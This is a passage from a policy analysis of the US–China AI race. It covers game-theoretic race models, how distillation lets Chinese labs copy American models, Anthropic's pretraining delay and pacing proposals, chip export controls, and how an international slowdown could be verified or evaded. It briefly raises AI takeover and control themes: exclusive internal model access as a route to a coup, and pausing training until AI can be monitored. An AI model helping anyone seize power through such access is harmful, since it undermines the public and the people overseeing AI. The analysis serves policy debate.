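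A government can therefore no longer add much by spending money, but it could still pool competitors' chips. By Epoch's middle estimates, the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. OpenAI's compute has recently grown four-fold a year, and at that rate pooling the developers' chips would have saved about 11 months. Taking all the chips held by the five big owners would have given eight times OpenAI's compute and saved about a year and a half.

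But those chips are already in use. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers. A project that took all of it for 100 days would have to switch off ChatGPT, and much of the business software that runs on rented chips would stop as well. If the government took only the research half, the national run would be half as large, which would shorten its lead by six months at four-fold annual growth. Voters and companies might accept the shutdown in a war. In peacetime, the government would more likely settle for the smaller run, or leave the work to the companies and buy the result.

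## Who gains and who loses when AI development slows

A national project would speed up AI development, but many people in the industry now want to slow it down. The usual objection to a slowdown is that China would take the lead. Whether it would depends on who slows down and how much the others have been relying on them.

There is little direct experience of slowing AI development. As of early December 2026, no group of companies had slowed down together and no two governments had agreed on a limit. Anthropic was the only leading company to have announced a delay in training, and the delay had not ended. Only chip controls have a record of several years. Nearly all the other evidence, including the evidence for most of the effects in this table, comes from models and arguments.

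| Who slows | Leading American companies | Developers of open models | State projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | It loses some ground to its American rivals | Little changes, because they can still learn from the other leaders | Little changes |
| All American companies | Their lead over China shrinks | They get closer to the frontier but have fewer new models to learn from | Public projects catch up a little, and a military project exempt from the limits gains more |
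| The US and China together | They keep their places but earn less from new models | They may lose the right to publish their best models | Open projects trail by less, and a secret one could take the lead |
| China only, through chip controls | Their lead grows | Chinese developers fall back, and so do products built on their weights | China's government has fewer chips to share between companies and the army |

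### Race models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

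Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff from doing so is at most *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as *d* is at least *es*, so the leader can choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

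Amodei has written, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In this model, he is right only if enmity is total (*e* = 1). A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then maintain a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level the leader can maintain by as much as doubling its lead would. If *e* is 0.5, it can maintain 0.6, because the follower would rather see its rival win than take the risks needed to overtake it.

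More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so, more surprisingly, does information about the teams' capabilities. Suppose two teams have total enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level averages only a third, because the teams often discover that they are close in capability. With five teams and no information, each would choose 0.2.

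In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualify the result about information. In the older model the team with the highest score always wins, whereas in theirs a lead only makes winning more likely. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes winning much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Teams cut corners on safety when they learn they are close, but compete less when they learn they are far apart. Overall, a race is safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive.

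Some current proposals would give competitors this kind of information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of how fast the company's pretraining (the long first stage of training) is improving, and Amodei wants outside evaluators in every leading company to publish their main findings. Judging by the two models, such openness is safer when the leader is far ahead. It could backfire between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close together, if both believe a small lead would decide everything.

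Neither model includes copying, which is a serious omission for anyone applying them to China. Each team has its own capability, and slowing the leader does not slow the follower.

### A pause of six weeks, worked through

*“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, people and data and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes.

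Chinese models have trailed the leader by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a leader with that advantage stopped completely for six weeks, or 1.4 months, while the follower kept advancing independently at the usual speed, the lead would fall to 5.6 months.

Now suppose that the follower would be 14 months behind if it worked alone, and that copying the leader closes half of that distance. During the pause, the follower's own work moves it forward by 1.4 months, so working alone it would be 12.6 months behind. Copying again closes half the distance, which leaves a lead of 6.3 months. The same reasoning gives these results for other cases:

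| Share of the distance that copying closes | Lead after a six-week stop | Lead after a twelve-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 months | Follower 5 months ahead |
| A quarter | 6.0 months | Follower 2.7 months ahead |
| Half | 6.3 months | Leader 1 month ahead |

Copying makes a difference of only three weeks in a short pause, but it could decide who is ahead in a year-long pause. The illustration understates the leader's loss because it assumes that copying is instant. The follower could spend months learning from models the leader has already released, so the leader might lose nearly the full six weeks in a short pause.

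The main estimate of how much Chinese laboratories gain by copying American models comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. IFP estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

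IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments, in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but it is much weaker evidence about K3, which was already strong and whose makers could not see the American models' full reasoning.

ChinaTalk thinks 6.5 months is too low, because distillation is only one of the ways a company can benefit from following the leaders. A company that waits a few months can often pay much less for the same training exercises. It can also hire the leaders' staff, or try a method because a competitor has shown that it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein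 shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

Some evidence also doesn't depend on estimates of distillation. If scaling01 is right that China will need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, a follower takes longer to reach the leader's current level than the usual figure of seven months. Overall, copying probably closes between a quarter and a half of the gap, but nobody has measured this directly.

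### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment (making the model behave as people intend) and better protection for the weights, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

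The next day, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes the figure from the project's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The median is the middle result across a range of uncertain assumptions.

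The estimated overall delay is about a twentieth of the six weeks, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. Its staff can still invent better methods to use in January and improve their existing models with further training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If so, the date of the next pretraining run doesn't matter much. Lifland thinks this estimate of the delay is slightly too low.

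Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic may well lose customers if OpenAI releases a better model during a six-week delay, even if the delay hardly changes when anyone develops dangerous AI.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to slow AI development more than the one-time delay to pretraining, provided the company keeps doing it. The wait applies to every new model, so the lost time accumulates. His median estimates are a delay of about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work.

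Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't make them more reliable. During the wait, companies would use their previous AI model for research, and it would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down would buy "even an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

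Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because no outsider saw the original date and the company alone decides when it is ready. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

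It is hard to see who has gained so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so its customers got new models and Chinese developers had new ones to copy. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, since Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on the day of the announcement. But the rise is poor evidence about the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

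Anthropic may have helped its rivals by holding back Mythos, a finished model it could have sold, until June. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches recounts. The likely winners were other American companies, because the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI had one fewer strong model to learn from during those months.

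### If every American company slowed

Several of Anthropic's competitors have supported a slowdown in principle. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. After Amodei's first essay that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The White House later allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards (Mowshowitz, *AI #188*), but this falls far short of an agreed limit on the pace of development.

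ChinaTalk compares two ways for American companies to slow down. They could limit what goes into research, such as compute or help from AI, or they could continue at full speed and wait longer before releasing their models.

American companies that limited their compute would lose less of their lead than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives them a 13-month lead, as IFP estimates, each doubling adds 3.25 months. Giving up half their compute would leave them an eight-fold advantage and a lead of 9.75 months, and giving up three-quarters would leave a four-fold advantage and a lead of 6.5 months. Distillation would reduce the real lead further. The calculation also assumes that the past relationship between compute and progress continues, which may change as AI does more of the research.

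Delaying releases might not reduce American companies' lead over Chinese developers. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older. They might fall further behind the best American models, even though their models would look closer to the American models on sale. Some customers would probably switch to open models, although ChinaTalk doubts that most of the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies.

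Longer delays in releasing models widen the gap between the models that companies use internally and those available to everyone else. Forethought considers such exclusive access one of the main ways AI could enable a coup. People who worry about concentrated power should therefore prefer limits on research over longer secrecy about its results.

Limits on training can also let unused advances build up. Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but point out that companies would keep inventing better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement could then very quickly reach the level AI would have reached without it, and a spy could take the methods to a country that hadn't joined. They also want limits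 on this research, though those limits would be harder to check.

A slowdown would have mixed effects on state projects. If the frontier stood still for a year, Apertus could close about half of its two-year gap, provided its funding continued, but it would still not be a substitute for Claude. If Congress limited companies but exempted the armed forces, the Pentagon could hire the companies' researchers and rent their idle chips. A safety measure could then create a state-led project, which companies have so far made unnecessary.

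Commentators disagree about how long a slowdown could last. Amodei thinks a modest one can be enough, while Lifland thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last. The AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he believes the American lead would last longer than Amodei expects, because China would struggle to advance the frontier on its own.

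Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. If so, the United States could keep widening its lead without ever deciding that it was safe to slow down.

### Slowing only China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions are in effect a slowdown aimed at one country, and they seem to have partly worked. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats the figure of a 16-fold American advantage in compute. Hindustan Times reports that some American technology giants each have more AI chips than all their Chinese competitors combined.

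Export controls explain only part of the difference in compute between Chinese and American laboratories. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of both export controls and a lack of money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even without export controls, they would buy far fewer chips than the American companies.

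Chinese companies have also found ways around the rules. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The number is very uncertain, and their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which the Commerce Department's November rule is meant to stop. The 16-fold estimate includes these rented chips, so the American advantage should grow if the rule works.

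Anthropic argues in an essay about AI leadership in 2028 that closing these gaps and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is close to IFP's 13 months. The upper figure requires further assumptions, such as that AI speeds up research most in the country with the most chips. Anthropic would profit from a longer lead, so its estimate deserves some suspicion.

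A common objection is that the export controls made Chinese companies more efficient. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) offers some support for this. The company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips, and its engineers wrote special code to work around their limits. They would have had less reason to do so with better chips.

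ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can test more ideas, so they should find at least as many ways to save compute. American companies can also adopt any improvement that DeepSeek publishes. The chip shortage probably did make Chinese engineers focus on efficiency, but it is unlikely to have made China better at AI overall than it would have been with plenty of chips.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, so that foreign providers with more chips could serve customers abroad. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission contrasts America's advantage in compute with China's strategy of cheap, open models, but doesn't claim that one caused the other. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are short of chips, publish their best models, while the much richer Alibaba has withheld some of its best. That fits the argument, but Alibaba also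 has a large cloud business that profits from keeping a model to itself. Companies can also have other reasons to publish, since Meta released Llama's weights despite having plenty of chips.

If the argument is right, the controls have slowed Chinese AI while giving everyone else more models that Beijing can't switch off. This might not hold under tighter controls, because a Chinese model that was two years behind would attract few users even if it were free.

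Chip controls limit a Chinese state project at the frontier more than they limit everyday repression. A secret frontier model would need huge numbers of advanced chips, but a police force searching case files with DeepSeek needs only a few, which Chinese factories can supply.

### A slowdown agreed with China

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would have to fear that the other was using the time to overtake it. Lifland wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The race models offer some support for negotiating, because in them an agreement that made each side less afraid of the other winning would lower the risk even if it didn't change the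 lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first is an objection to a pause that includes China, and even that objection is much weaker if both sides keep their promises. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

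Amodei does favour some cooperation. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report on his September essay, lists four levels:

1. a ban on clearly dangerous uses of AI
2. shared testing of models before release
3. a limit on how fast AI can improve itself
4. a broad slowdown or temporary halt

He thinks the fourth is unlikely soon, because it would be hard to check and a country might cheat. The two governments have begun more modestly, with the White House taking steps during a Chinese state visit in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

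Beijing also has reasons to be wary. An agreement that froze AI development in both countries would preserve the American lead, and Amodei wants to keep the chip controls in place during the talks. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify, but if the agreement then failed, China could use the chips it had bought to catch up.

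Large training runs would be the easiest thing to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the compute used in training, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would be hard to hide, but one on the scale of Kimi K2.5 would fit in an ordinary data centre.

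Research is much harder to monitor than training runs. Inspectors could count the chips in a building without knowing whether a company was using them to answer customers' questions or to test a better algorithm. To find out, they would need access to the company's most valuable secrets. Mowshowitz observes that American companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. These companies would presumably be even less willing to admit inspectors from China.

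Weights that are already public would make cheating easier. Normally, a government that wanted to break the agreement would have to start with a large pretraining run, the stage other countries are most likely to notice. With K3, a government could skip that stage and improve the model with further training in a smaller data centre, and a company in a country that never signed could do the same. An agreement that limited only large pretraining runs would therefore have a serious gap, which would grow with every strong model published.

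Open models would also keep catching up. If the frontier stood still and Moonshot could keep developing models until it caught up, the company might publish one as good as the best American model within about a year. Everyone would then have the capabilities that had worried the two governments enough to stop. The governments would probably respond by restricting publication, and China's draft export controls could give Beijing a way to do so.

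Such restrictions would worry people who support open models as a defence against authoritarian control, because the two governments would have to know where the large chip clusters are, monitor their use and decide which models the public may have. The restrictions would also make it harder for China to build a secret military model, the danger Amodei fears most. A narrower agreement could avoid some of the drawbacks by limiting only the most capable new models and leaving published ones alone.
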